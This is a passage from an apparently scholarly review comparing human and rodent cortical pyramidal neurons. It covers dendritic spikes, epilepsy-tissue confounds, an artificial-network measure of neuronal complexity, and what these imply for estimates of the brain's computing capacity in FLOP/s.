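A little evidence comes from living monkeys. *Targeted Patching and Dendritic Ca2+ Imaging in Nonhuman Primate Brain in vivo* describes calcium imaging in marmoset cortex, where even a single action potential produced a calcium signal in effectively all the dendritic branches imaged. The signals were consistent with those in mouse layer 2/3. But the action potentials had started near the soma, so the signals show that marmoset dendrites have calcium channels, not whether the dendrites can start a dCaAP.

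It would be useful to look for dCaAPs, dendritic spikes that shrink with stronger current, in layer 2/3 neurons from healthy, drug-free macaques. If they were found there, dCaAPs would be neither unique to humans nor a product of disease. Not finding them would be harder to interpret, because human evolution, diseased tissue or the larger size of human neurons could explain the difference.

### Longer mouse neurons burst more

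Galloni and colleagues (2020), in *Apical length governs computational diversity of layer 5 pyramidal neurons*, studied the effect of apical dendrite length within one species by comparing two neighbouring areas of mouse cortex. They selected the same type of layer 5 neuron in both, mostly by injecting a tracer into the part of the thalamus to which these cells project. The apical trunk averaged 409 µm in the primary visual cortex (22 cells) and 313 µm in the medial secondary visual cortex (26 cells). In the 13 cells they traced fully, the tuft and basal dendrites had similar lengths and numbers of branch points in the two areas.

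The researchers paired an action potential at the soma with stimulation of inputs near the tuft, a combination that can set off a calcium spike and a burst. This produced a burst of at least three action potentials in 10 of 21 neurons from the primary area but only 1 of 18 from the secondary area. They also triggered three action potentials in quick succession at the soma and measured the depolarization that followed, which grows when the dendrite produces a calcium spike. It was about twice as large in neurons from the primary area (91 compared with 42 mV·ms).

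Trunk length accounted for only 15% of the variation in this depolarization between cells, so the recordings alone are modest evidence that length is the cause. The simulations provide more direct evidence. In a simplified model neuron, shortening the trunk from 600 to 200 µm was enough to abolish the burst. With a trunk shorter than about 350 µm, the model neuron produced no calcium spike, however many calcium channels the researchers added.

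In the model, the trunk's sodium channels widen an action potential as it travels up the trunk. When the trunk is longer, the action potential depolarizes the tuft more strongly and for longer, which opens more calcium channels.

Length has the opposite effect here to that in the 2018 comparison, where the longer human neurons burst less than the rat neurons. Scale may matter, because the apical trunk in the 2018 human model was 1,250 µm long, three times the average in the mouse primary visual cortex. A signal could benefit from a few hundred extra micrometres but still fail over a much greater distance.

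Channel density probably matters too. In both the 2018 simulations of a lengthened rat neuron and those of Galloni and colleagues, extra length did not isolate the tuft if the dendrite had enough active channels.

Neurons also differ between cortical regions within a species. In the mouse results, layer 5 neurons from two adjacent cortical areas showed nearly opposite tendencies to burst when tuft and soma were active together. In macaques, Dembrow, Sawchuk and colleagues, in *Areal specializations in the morpho-electric and transcriptomic properties*, found many differences in shape and electrical behaviour between extratelencephalic (ET) neurons from different cortical areas. Researchers who compare human temporal cortex with rodent visual or somatosensory cortex could therefore mistake a regional difference for a species difference.

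### Finding a rodent cell of the right length

Many human layer 2/3 neurons are several times as long as their rodent counterparts. Layers 2 and 3 are much thinner in the mouse, so no mouse neuron in these layers matches those human cells in length.

Rat layer 5 neurons can help separate the effect of length from that of species, since Yoon describes rat ET cells as comparable in size to human layer 2/3 neurons. If human layer 2/3 neurons share a property with rat layer 5 neurons but not with rat layer 2/3 neurons, length is the likely cause. If both kinds of rat neuron lack the property, species or diseased tissue is a more likely cause. Yoon's rule linking amplification to distance from the apical trunk held in all three groups, so it seems to depend on neither length nor species.

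The same control is evidence against length as the cause of dCaAPs. Rat layer 5 dendrites are long enough, but their calcium spikes last much longer than dCaAPs and grow with stronger current. The control is imperfect because it removes the difference in length but introduces a difference in cell type. Models of layer 5 ET neurons include a zone dense with calcium channels around the main fork of the apical dendrite, and layer 2/3 neurons may lack a similar zone.

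Length may still affect how human layer 2/3 neurons process their inputs. *Non-apical plateau potentials and persistent firing induced by metabotropic cholinergic modulation*, a study of rat prefrontal cortex, describes long-lasting depolarizations in layer 2/3 neurons that do not start in the apical dendrite. These depolarizations are therefore poorly suited to combining inputs at the top of the cell with inputs at its base, as rodent layer 5 neurons do. The study leaves open whether the longer layer 2/3 neurons of humans and other primates combine these inputs more like rodent layer 5 neurons.

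Researchers could also compare short and long neurons from the same patient, which would keep medical history constant. Neurons in layer 2, near the brain surface, are shorter than those deep in layer 3. But cell types also change with depth, so researchers would need gene expression data to compare neurons of the same type.

For dendritic shape, rescaling tracings can substitute for comparing cells of the same size. When Kanari and colleagues rescaled their human and mouse tracings to the same total size, the two species still formed distinct groups. They also could not turn a mouse neuron into a human one by stretching it. Size is therefore a poor explanation for the branching pattern.

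### What epilepsy and its treatment might change

Surgeons do not remove living cortex from healthy people, so every slice of it comes from a patient with a medical condition. Moradi Chameh and colleagues discuss three possible controls for epileptic tissue. Post-mortem tissue can come from a healthy brain, but its quality is usually too poor for recordings. Cortex far from the seizure focus may look normal but still be abnormal. They consider normal-looking cortex from tumour operations the most reliable choice, although those patients also differ in medication and in the brain region that surgeons remove.

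Older studies found no significant change in resting voltage, input resistance or firing pattern in neurons from epilepsy patients, according to Moradi Chameh and colleagues. But neurons close to a seizure focus did differ in shape and in how readily they burst. The reviewers also suggest that epilepsy may make neurons of the same type more alike, a change that might not show up in a comparison of averages.

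Yoon tested the usual assumption by comparing 129 layer 2/3 neurons from 17 epilepsy patients with 43 from five tumour patients. Clinicians had judged both sets of tissue non-pathological, and Yoon expected to find no difference.

| Property | Epilepsy neurons compared with tumour neurons |
|---|---|
| Input resistance | Lower |
| Smallest current that makes the cell fire | Higher |
| Action potentials at that current | 2.1 compared with 3.9 on average |
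| Firing rate | Lower at every current tested |
| Width of the action potential | About 15% greater |
| Voltage sag | Smaller |
| Resting voltage | No significant difference |
| Depolarization at the soma when amplification begins | Higher |

Surprisingly, the epilepsy neurons were less excitable than the tumour neurons. In an earlier study that Yoon took part in, neurons from the seizure focus itself had a higher input resistance and fired more than tumour neurons. Anti-seizure drugs could explain the lower excitability away from the focus, because many of them act on the channels that control excitability. Tumours can also alter nearby synapses, so the tumour neurons are not a healthy baseline.

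The threshold for amplification differed with diagnosis, but the rate at which it fell with distance from the trunk did not. Ratios or slopes measured within each cell or group may therefore be safer to compare across species than absolute values. The groups' cells also came from different depths, although most of the differences between groups remained when Yoon compared cells at similar depths. All but one of the measurements from more distant tuft sites came from epilepsy patients. There were five tumour patients, so a few unusual people could have influenced the result.

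Yoon's comparison is relevant to the ten-species study because, according to MIT News, that study's human neurons came from epilepsy patients. A smaller sag suggests less HCN current, and Yoon suggests that the wider action potentials could reflect fewer potassium channels of one kind. HCN and potassium channels are the two families that were unexpectedly sparse in human layer 5. Yoon's cells came from layer 2/3, however, and a modest difference between patient groups would not by itself explain a large departure from the rule. Disease or drugs could still account for some of that departure, and measurements in layer 5 tissue from seizure-free tumour patients would show how much.

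Epilepsy is a less likely cause of dCaAPs. *Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials* points out that they also occurred in slices from tumour patients, though Gidon and colleagues had only three of these.

The anatomical findings are better supported. Mohan and colleagues found that dendritic shape did not vary with disease, which Moradi Chameh and colleagues take as a sign that illness had not altered it. This is a good argument against the claim that epilepsy produced the large dendritic trees. But it provides little evidence about ion channels, which a drug can affect without changing a cell's shape. The comparison was also among patients, so it could have missed a change common to all of them.

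Age and time since surgery add further uncertainty. Yoon usually recorded from human slices about 48 hours after surgery, but sometimes as late as 120 hours. The rats were 12 to 13 weeks old, while the patients were adults, decades older, and many had taken medication for years. Fişek and Häusser add that researchers would also have to account for the patient's cognitive condition.

*Phylogenetic divergence of GABAB receptor signaling in neocortical networks over adult life*, a 2025 study of inhibition, offers a better-controlled comparison. It used cortex from 53 tumour patients aged 28 to 77. It first compared neurons from the 29 patients who had no seizures and had not taken levetiracetam, an anti-seizure drug, with neurons from rats aged 1, 6–8 and 12–14 months. Basic excitability still differed between the species in layers 2/3 and 5, so epilepsy and the use of young rats cannot explain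 every difference between human and rodent neurons. However, the rat cells all came from the primary somatosensory cortex, while the human cells came from different areas depending on where each patient needed surgery.

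## Is a human neuron harder for an artificial network to imitate than a rat neuron?

In simulations, human neurons are harder to imitate. Researchers trained the same kind of artificial network to predict the spikes of 12 model human neurons and 12 model rat neurons, and its error was about twice as large for the human ones. Most of that difference comes from the disputed synapse values they gave the human models. All the models also had passive dendrites, so the comparison leaves out calcium-mediated dendritic action potentials (dCaAPs) and every other spike that needs sodium or calcium channels in the dendrite.

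Measuring properties one at a time, such as the length of a dendrite or the strength of a synapse, doesn't show their combined effect. One way to test that effect is to have an artificial network imitate the whole cell. A small network should predict a neuron's output well if the neuron simply adds up its inputs, but make more mistakes if the inputs interact in many different ways.

### A deep network that imitates a rat neuron

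*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) introduced this approach. Beniaguev, Segev and London took a detailed compartmental model of a rat layer 5 pyramidal neuron, drove its synapses with varied patterns of input, and recorded the voltage and action potentials at the soma. They then trained an artificial network to predict this output to the nearest millisecond from the same input.

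The artificial network is a temporal convolutional network (TCN). Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs over a stretch of the recent past and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The second layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. Extra layers let the network represent more complicated interactions between inputs, so the number of layers it needs to imitate a neuron is a rough measure of that neuron's complexity.

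*Functional Connectome* (2022) reports that the network that matched the rat neuron had seven hidden layers of 128 units each, but that a single hidden layer was enough to match a simulated neuron without NMDA receptors. These receptors therefore seem to account for most of the depth. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (Beniaguev, 2023) gives a range of five to eight layers.

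The number of layers is an imprecise measure because accuracy improves gradually as layers are added. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the original networks were close to their best accuracy with four layers. Whether a network needs four layers or seven to imitate a neuron therefore depends on how much error the researcher accepts.

### Turning the error into a score

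The same laboratory later kept the network fixed and compared its error between neurons. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues modelled 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons, three per species from each of layers 2/3, 4, 5 and 6. PNAS published the work in July 2026 as *Dendritic morphology and synaptic nonlinearities enhance functional complexity in human cortical neurons*.

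For each neuron, the researchers ran 12,000 ten-second simulations with random excitatory and inhibitory input. They used 10,000 to train the networks, 1,000 to choose among versions, and 1,000 for the final test. They adjusted the input rates so that every neuron fired about once a second, because a difference in firing rate could distort the comparison. Each network had three layers of 128 units, and the researchers trained three per neuron from different random starting weights.

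For every millisecond, the network outputs a number that is higher when an action potential is more likely. Turning these numbers into yes-or-no predictions requires a cutoff, and a lower cutoff detects more action potentials but also produces more false alarms. A curve plots the share of action potentials detected against the share of silent milliseconds wrongly flagged, for every possible cutoff. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen millisecond with an action potential gets a higher number than a randomly chosen silent one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

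The Functional Complexity Index (FCI) turns the AUC into a score that rises with the error:

FCI = log₁₀(1000(1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000(1 − 0.9)).

The denominator equals 2, so an AUC of 0.999 gives a score of 0 and an AUC of 0.9 gives a score of 1. A circulating copy of the preprint has a minus sign where the denominator should have a multiplication sign, which would make every score about a third lower. *FCI neuron TCNs*, the researchers' public release of their trained networks on Hugging Face, has the correct formula.

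The preprint uses one human and one rat neuron from layer 2/3 as examples. The human neuron had an AUC of 0.99277, so 1000(1 − AUC) is 7.23. The logarithm of 7.23 is 0.859, and half of that gives a score of about 0.43. The rat neuron had an AUC of 0.99763, which gives 2.37, a logarithm of 0.375 and a score of about 0.19. The researchers calculated the scores in the table from unrounded values.

| | 1 − AUC | Silent milliseconds per second ranked above an average action potential | FCI |
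|---|---|---|---|
| Example human neuron | 0.0072 | 7.2 | 0.4294 |
| Example rat neuron | 0.0024 | 2.4 | 0.1877 |
| Average of 12 human neurons | 0.0058 | 5.8 | 0.3803 |
| Average of 12 rat neurons | 0.0028 | 2.8 | 0.2244 |

The network reached an AUC above 0.99 for all 24 neurons. But the neurons are silent for about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so even a small chance of ranking a silent millisecond too high adds up to several mistakes per action potential. The network also missed some of the action potentials in the example neurons.

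The average human score is 69% higher than the average rat score, but this percentage has little meaning because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Replacing 1,000 with 10,000 in both halves of the formula would give scores of about 0.59 for human neurons and 0.48 for rat neurons from the same AUCs, a difference of 22%. The twofold difference in 1 − AUC does not depend on the number chosen.

### How firm is the difference between the models?

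Every human model scored higher than every rat model, with human scores from 0.31 to 0.43 and rat scores from 0.19 to 0.25. For each neuron, the PNAS paper reports the lowest score among its three networks. Averaging all three instead gives 0.39 for the human neurons and 0.24 for the rat neurons, so this choice barely affects the gap. Some networks kept improving after the researchers scored them. Using the best result from the whole training run lowers both averages slightly, to 0.378 and 0.220.

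The 24 scores in the PNAS paper, which the Hugging Face release reproduces, have the same averages as those in the preprint, so the main result did not change before publication. Dolan's (2026) news report on the published paper, *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, describes the same design and main findings.

The difference between the species is highly significant (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹), but the test accounts only for variation among the models. All 12 human models have the same synapse settings. If those settings are wrong, all the human scores are wrong. Adding more neurons with the same settings would lower the p-value without correcting the error.

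### Synapses account for most of the gap

To separate the effect of shape from that of synapses, Aizenbud and colleagues gave all 24 neurons rat synapses. The average human score fell from 0.38 to about 0.26, while the rat average stayed at 0.22. Human neurons still scored higher (p = 0.022), but the gap had shrunk by about three quarters. The network's error, measured as 1 − AUC, had been twice as large for human neurons as for rat neurons and was now about 20% larger.

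Human synapses also raised the scores of rat-shaped neurons. The modeled human synapses have larger conductances than the rat ones, and their NMDA receptors have a steeper voltage dependence (a higher γ in the equation for the magnesium block). Compared with ordinary rat synapses, rat synapses with the human γ raised the scores only slightly, and so did human synapses with the rat γ, so the large increase required both changes.

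The researchers also activated increasing numbers of synapses on one oblique branch of a human neuron. With human conductances, 50 active synapses produced an NMDA spike whether γ was human or rat. When both the conductances and γ were human, the response rose abruptly at about 35 synapses. The version with human conductances and the rat γ could therefore produce NMDA spikes, but it scored only slightly higher than the rat version.

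Aizenbud and colleagues conclude that the stronger nonlinearity of human NMDA receptors is the main reason synapses matter. Their results support this only if "nonlinearity" includes the effect of larger conductances, because changing γ alone did little.

### Larger trees and longer middle branches

Some of the difference remains when all the neurons have the same synapses, so shape matters too. The researchers compared 58 features of each dendritic tree with the scores. Total dendritic surface area was the best single predictor and accounted for 74% of the variation (R² = 0.74). The number of bifurcation branches, which start at one fork and end at another, accounted for only 29%, and their total length for 45%.

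Adding the length of the longest bifurcation branch to the surface area raised R² to 0.81, and the best set of four features reached 0.88. In the fits with more features, length in the trunk and terminal branches lowered a neuron's predicted score, so for the same total area, a neuron with more of its length between forks was predicted to score higher. This is a little surprising, because NMDA spikes are easiest to trigger in terminal branches, and the length of these branches helps isolate the spikes from each other in the earlier models by Eyal and colleagues.

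These fits are weak evidence of exactly which features matter. With 58 features and only 24 neurons, some combinations will predict the scores well by chance. In the preprint, 23 features explain the scores completely, but a linear formula with 23 coefficients and a constant can fit almost any 24 numbers exactly.

The R² for surface area may also include some of the effect of synapses. In the main comparison, the human neurons had both larger dendrites and stronger synapses, so if the researchers used the scores from that comparison for the correlations, surface area would partly indicate which neurons had human synapses. The preprint does not make clear whether they used those scores or the ones with rat synapses throughout.

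### The ranking of the layers reverses

The averages below come from the three neurons in each layer, using the scores in the Hugging Face release.

| Layer | Average rat FCI | Average human FCI |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.210 | 0.422 |
| 4 | 0.228 | 0.378 |
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.374 |
| 6 | 0.214 | 0.347 |

In rats, layer 5 neurons scored highest, significantly above those in layer 2/3 (p = 0.048). In humans, layer 2/3 neurons scored highest, significantly above those in layer 4 (p = 0.013) and layer 5 (p = 0.010). Aizenbud and colleagues connect this with the expansion of layer 2/3 in the human cortex, which would give humans more of these neurons as well as more complex ones.

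The reversal is less certain than the difference between species. Four layers allow six pairwise comparisons in each species, and none of the three p-values would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests. Scores can also vary a lot within a layer. The three human layer 6 neurons scored 0.31, 0.33 and 0.40, a wider range than the difference between the averages for layers 2/3 and 5.

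All the human models used the same synapse settings, so differences between human layers must come from the neurons' shapes. But those settings are from layer 2/3, and the real ranking could differ if synapses in layers 4 to 6 of the human cortex are weaker or stronger.

### What the models leave out

The models have voltage-gated sodium and potassium channels in the soma and axon but none in the dendrites, so they cannot produce the dCaAPs of human layer 2/3 neurons or the calcium spikes of rat layer 5 neurons. They also lack dendritic h-channels. One rat model is a layer 5 neuron from the same modelling study as the neuron used in the 2020 work, but without its dendritic channels.

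Adding the missing channels might widen the gap between human and rat neurons in layer 2/3 and narrow it in layer 5. A dCaAP that shrinks as input grows would probably make a human layer 2/3 neuron harder to predict. Calcium spikes that turn single action potentials into bursts could also make a rat layer 5 neuron harder to predict, while human layer 5 neurons seem to burst less. Aizenbud and colleagues left these channels out because few models of active dendrites have been checked against recordings.

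The passive membrane properties are the same in every model, with a specific membrane capacitance of 1 µF/cm², so the result does not depend on the disputed claim that human membranes have half the usual capacitance. This choice creates a mismatch with the conductances of human synapses, which Eyal and colleagues estimated using the lower capacitance. At 1 µF/cm², their models would probably have needed larger conductances to match the same recordings, and larger conductances might raise the human scores further.

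The dispute over human NMDA responses is a more serious problem. The preprint cites work by Testa-Silva and colleagues as conflicting evidence, but all its human models use the values from Eyal and colleagues. Synapses account for most of the gap, so the choice of NMDA values matters more than any detail of the dendrites' shape.

Each model also assumes one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse per micrometre of dendrite, so a longer tree receives more inputs. At the average lengths that Kanari and colleagues traced in layer 2/3, this would give a human neuron about twice as many synapses as a mouse neuron. The densities measured by electron microscopy, 0.88 per micrometre in humans and 2.15 in mice, would give the human neuron slightly fewer. If rats have a synapse density similar to that of mice, the rat models have less than half the synapses they should. If human dendrites have the denser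 synapses, as spine counts suggest, the models understate the human advantage.

Longer dendritic trees usually have more surface area, so the strong correlation with area could partly reflect the number of inputs. Simulating the same neurons with equal numbers of synapses, spread more thinly over the longer trees, would show how much of the effect of shape remains.

### How much depends on the network?

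The difficulty of imitating a neuron also depends on how well the network suits the task. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) imitated the simulated rat neuron from the 2020 work with far smaller networks. A TCN has no memory from one millisecond to the next, so it must reprocess the recent past at each step. Their network, the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron, stores information about the past in a set of values that fade over time, roughly as the voltage across a membrane does. At each step, a small network with one hidden layer updates these values from the new input. A variant called Branch-ELM first adds neighbouring inputs together, as a stretch of dendrite might.

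| Network | Adjustable parameters for an AUC of about 0.991 |
|---|---|
| TCN | 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| ELM | 53,000 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,000 |

The neuron is the same in every row, but the number of parameters varies more than a thousandfold. Much of the apparent complexity in the 2020 result therefore came from using a network poorly suited to neurons. But accuracy fell considerably when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer, so some of the complexity was real, and the rat neuron does more than add up its inputs.

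Aizenbud and colleagues used the same type of TCN for both species, but that type might suit rat neurons better. For instance, signals from the far end of a human dendrite take longer to arrive, which could make a human neuron harder to imitate for a network without memory. No one seems to have repeated the comparison with an ELM network. If the gap persisted, it would be better evidence that the neurons themselves differ.

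The preprint reports that the ranking of the neurons stayed almost the same when the researchers gave the TCN two or seven layers instead of three, but it does not show the results. The Hugging Face release includes final scores for networks with one, two, three and seven layers, so others can check the ranking. The size of the gap changes more with depth than the ranking does. Dolan reports that a network that is too shallow or too deep shrinks the differences between neurons, and that the researchers chose three layers as a middle ground.

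The amount of training data may matter too. The first layer of a TCN needs weights for every input, so the network for a neuron with more synapses has more weights to learn. But the training simulations contain about 100,000 action potentials for each neuron, regardless of size. More data might therefore remove some of the extra error for human neurons. Testing this would require more simulations, not just longer training on the same ones, to see whether the human scores fall faster than the rat ones.

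Spieler and colleagues report that the 2020 work used an AUC of 0.991 as the standard for a good match. Every network in the published comparison scored at least 0.992. By that standard, three layers are enough for all 12 human neurons, although the original rat neuron needed five to eight. The two results are not directly comparable because the inputs and firing rates differed. Still, the dendritic channels that the newer models lack may affect the difficulty at least as much as the species does.

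### Is a neuron that is harder to imitate more powerful?

A high score means that a neuron's output is hard to predict, not that its computation is useful. A function that scrambles its inputs can be very hard for a network to learn yet useless for recognising a face or planning a movement.

Part of the gap between human and rat neurons may come from timing. The researchers scored the predictions in steps of one millisecond, so an action potential predicted three milliseconds late counts as an error. If longer dendrites make the timing of action potentials harder to predict in human neurons, these neurons would score as harder to imitate even if the network correctly predicted which inputs make them fire. Scoring the same predictions in steps of five or ten milliseconds would show how much of the gap comes from timing. Precise timing could be useful to the brain, but it is a different ability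 from combining inputs in complicated ways.

The input was also random. In a living brain, many inputs are active together in regular patterns, and learning may place related synapses near each other. A neuron could score high for complexity on random input but show little of it on the patterns it normally receives, or the reverse.

A more direct test would measure what a neuron can learn to do. Beniaguev describes a method that starts with a network that accurately imitates a neuron. A researcher can use the network to calculate how a small change in each input would affect the output, then work out where to place synapses so that the neuron performs a chosen task. He tried this with XOR and describes it as a first attempt with technical problems still to solve. Giving models of human and rat neurons the same tasks would show whether the human neurons can learn more of them.

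*The Secret of Human Intelligence* (Steigman, 2026), a press release about the PNAS paper, overstates the evidence. It describes human neurons as more complex than those of other mammals, but the study compared them only with rat neurons. It also compares a single human neuron to a deep neural network, although the same laboratory had already made this comparison for a rat neuron. Its example of telling cats from dogs in pictures does not match anything in the preprint, which tested only how well a network could imitate the neurons.

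A doubled error does not mean that a human neuron performs twice as many operations. To convert the result into FLOP/s, we would need to know how much larger a network has to be to predict a human neuron as accurately as a rat neuron. The FCI does not measure this, because it compares accuracy at a fixed number of layers and units.

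## Do brain compute estimates based on rodent neurons come out too low?

Brain compute estimates based on rodent neurons are probably too low, but not by much compared with the other uncertainties. If a human cortical pyramidal neuron takes three times as much computation to model as a rat one, a whole-brain estimate based on the rat neuron should rise by about 30%. Published estimates differ by factors of thousands or more. Many of them also count synapses instead of modelling neurons, and human synapse counts already include part of the effect of larger dendritic trees.

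### Two ways to count operations

Researchers usually express the brain's computing capacity in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The brain doesn't work in these units, so the useful question is how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform the tasks a brain can.

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for Open Philanthropy (a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving). He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and he put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. Two separate calculations each gave him a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

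One calculation counts synaptic events, each of which is the arrival of one action potential at one synapse. The human brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith assumes that each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 action potentials per second, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events per second. His low estimate assigns one operation to each event, enough to add the synapse's weight to the cell's voltage. His high estimate assigns 100, which covers a published allowance of 40 operations for the rise and fall of the synaptic current, plus a margin for anything else the simple model omits.

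The other calculation multiplies the number of neurons by the compute needed to run a model of one neuron. Carlsmith rounds the number of neurons to 10¹¹.

| Neuron model | Operations per neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, the simple function used in many artificial networks | 1 per 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13 per ms | 10¹⁵ |
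| Hodgkin–Huxley model, one compartment with ion channels | 120 per 0.1 ms | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 10⁷ per ms | 10²¹ |
| Detailed compartmental model of a layer 5 neuron | perhaps 10¹⁰ per ms | 10²⁴ |

Carlsmith uses the first three rows for his range and thinks even the Hodgkin–Huxley model is probably more than the task requires. He allows another 1 to 100 operations per synaptic event for learning, which doesn't change the range.

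His colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimates in her work on when it would become feasible to train various kinds of AI system. Many current AI forecasts instead extrapolate measured trends in AI performance, such as the length of the tasks that systems can complete.

### Where rodent neurons enter

These calculations use human synapse and neuron counts. The first three neuron models have no dendrites, so they represent a rat neuron no better than a human one. If leaving out dendrites makes these totals too low, it would also make an estimate for a rat brain too low.

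The last two rows are based on rat dendrites. The detailed model is the simulated rat layer 5 neuron that Beniaguev and colleagues trained their network to imitate. For each millisecond, the first layer of that network combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps in 128 units, which takes 5.7 million multiplications, and the other six layers take 3.4 million. Each multiplication comes with an addition, so one neuron needs about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s and 10¹¹ neurons need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

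Carlsmith did not treat this figure as strong evidence for a high total, partly because a smaller network might perform the same task. Spieler and colleagues later found such a network, with roughly 8,000 parameters. If each parameter requires two operations per millisecond, as in the original network, the whole-brain figure falls to about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

Rodent recordings also provide evidence about the firing rate. Carlsmith cites rates in rat neurons, almost all below 10 per second, but gives most weight to calculations of how much firing the brain's energy supply can support. According to one such calculation, an average of 1.8 action potentials per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Several earlier estimates were based on assumed rates of 10 or 100 per second.

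### What dendrites add

Each estimate in the table assigns the same amount of compute to every neuron, with no separate allowance for human dendrites. Carlsmith says, though, that dendritic computation in general is probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much compute it takes to model whether a neuron fires.

He describes an argument for a limit on the compute that dendrites add, suggested by Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. A point neuron that sums 1,000 inputs, at one operation each, and then applies one nonlinear function, at ten operations, uses 1,010 operations. Suppose it also has ten dendritic sub-units, each of which applies its own nonlinear function to the sum of 100 of those inputs. Each sub-unit adds 11 operations, ten for its function and one to add its output at the soma, so the total rises to 1,120. A branching tree can't have more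 sub-units than inputs, so the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

The limit depends on counting every input at every time step. Carlsmith's synaptic estimate counts an input only when an action potential arrives. With 1,000 inputs that each fire once a second, about one action potential arrives per millisecond, so the additions take almost no compute and the nonlinear functions take most of it. If the computer has to recalculate every sub-unit each millisecond, 100 sub-units increase the compute about a hundredfold.

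Dendrites could make a point-neuron estimate far too low, but the difference between human and rat dendrites adds less than a factor of two, because rat neurons have sub-units too. In the models of Eyal and colleagues, human neurons could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once and rat neurons about 14. If each of these sites counts as a sub-unit, a human neuron needs 10% more compute than a rat neuron when every input requires an operation at every step, and about 70% more when only arriving action potentials do.

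### Larger trees can count twice

An estimate based on synaptic events has four terms:

FLOP/s = neurons × synapses per neuron × firing rate × operations per event.

If human dendrites are twice as long as rodent ones and carry twice as many synapses, a human synapse count already includes that doubling in the second term. Doubling the result because the dendrites are longer would count the same synapses twice. The last term needs a further correction only if each event takes more operations in a human neuron, for instance because its effect depends on more complicated interactions with its neighbours.

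The unresolved dispute over synapse numbers affects brain compute estimates only moderately. Estimates for a human cortical neuron range from about 10,000 to 46,000 synapses. For 16 billion cortical neurons, that gives 1.6 × 10¹⁴ to 7.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which is within the range Carlsmith uses for the whole brain.

Some estimates already allow for dendrites. According to Carlsmith, Ray Kurzweil's upper estimate from 2005 was 10¹⁹ calculations per second, for which he assigned 1,000 calculations to each synaptic event to cover nonlinear interactions in dendrites. Human dendrites might justify a larger allowance than rodent ones, but 1,000 is so generous that adding a separate factor for human neurons would probably count the same dendritic computation twice.

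An estimate that multiplies the number of neurons by the compute needed to run a rat neuron model has no term for human synapses. It leaves out all the extra inputs, branches and spike types of a human neuron, so it should be corrected for them.

Estimates based on heat don't model neurons, so they need no such correction. They are calculated by dividing the brain's power by the minimum energy that physics allows for an irreversible logical operation, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. In *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex*, Georgiev, Kolev and colleagues (2020) use this method to calculate about 1.2 × 10²¹ logical operations per second for the human cortex, which runs on about 4.4 W. This is an upper bound, and one FLOP takes many logical operations. Georgiev and colleagues also argue that the cortex computes at this limit, which is much more controversial.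 Carlsmith cites an estimate that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy.

Brain compute estimates are easy to get wrong. *Structural estimates of human computation*, an undated forum post, gives a figure of 1.7 × 10²⁴ logical operations. If that is a rate per second, the brain would need at least 5,000 W, hundreds of times what it uses.

### How large is the correction?

For an estimate based on a rat neuron model, suppose that a share f of the brain's neurons costs k times as much as the model assumes, and that the rest cost the same as before. The total then rises by a factor of

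1 + f(k − 1).

The formula and results below are illustrative arithmetic, not figures from Carlsmith or another published estimate. The cell counts come from Georgiev and colleagues, who use 86.06 billion neurons for the human brain, including 16.34 billion in the cortex, and say that over 70% of cortical neurons are pyramidal. If 80% of 16 billion cortical neurons are pyramidal, there are 12.8 billion of them, about 15% of the brain's neurons.

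| Cost of a human pyramidal neuron relative to the rat model (k) | Whole brain (f = 0.149) | Cortex alone (f = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 8.2 |

If pyramidal neurons make up only 70% of the cortex, the cortical factors for k = 3 and k = 10 fall to 2.4 and 7.3. Multiplying the rat network estimate of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s by the whole-brain factors gives 2.6 × 10²¹ and 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The whole-brain total would rise tenfold only if a human pyramidal neuron needed about 60 times as much compute as a rat one.

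The formula assumes that all neurons take the same amount of compute to model before the correction, which may not be true. Most neurons outside the cortex are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have only a few short dendrites. If a granule cell takes far less compute to model than a pyramidal neuron, f should be the pyramidal neurons' share of the total compute rather than their share of the cell count. The factor for the whole brain would then be closer to the factor for the cortex, though it could never exceed k.

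Even a factor of 8.2 is small compared with the disagreement between estimates. Carlsmith's preferred range spans a factor of 10,000. The earlier estimates he reviews that simply count synaptic events run from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 figures for brain emulation run from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of neural populations to 10⁴³ for one that tracks individual molecules. Assuming an average firing rate of 10 spikes per second instead of 1 raises a synaptic estimate tenfold, which is more than any correction in the table.

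### What would make a human neuron ten times as expensive?

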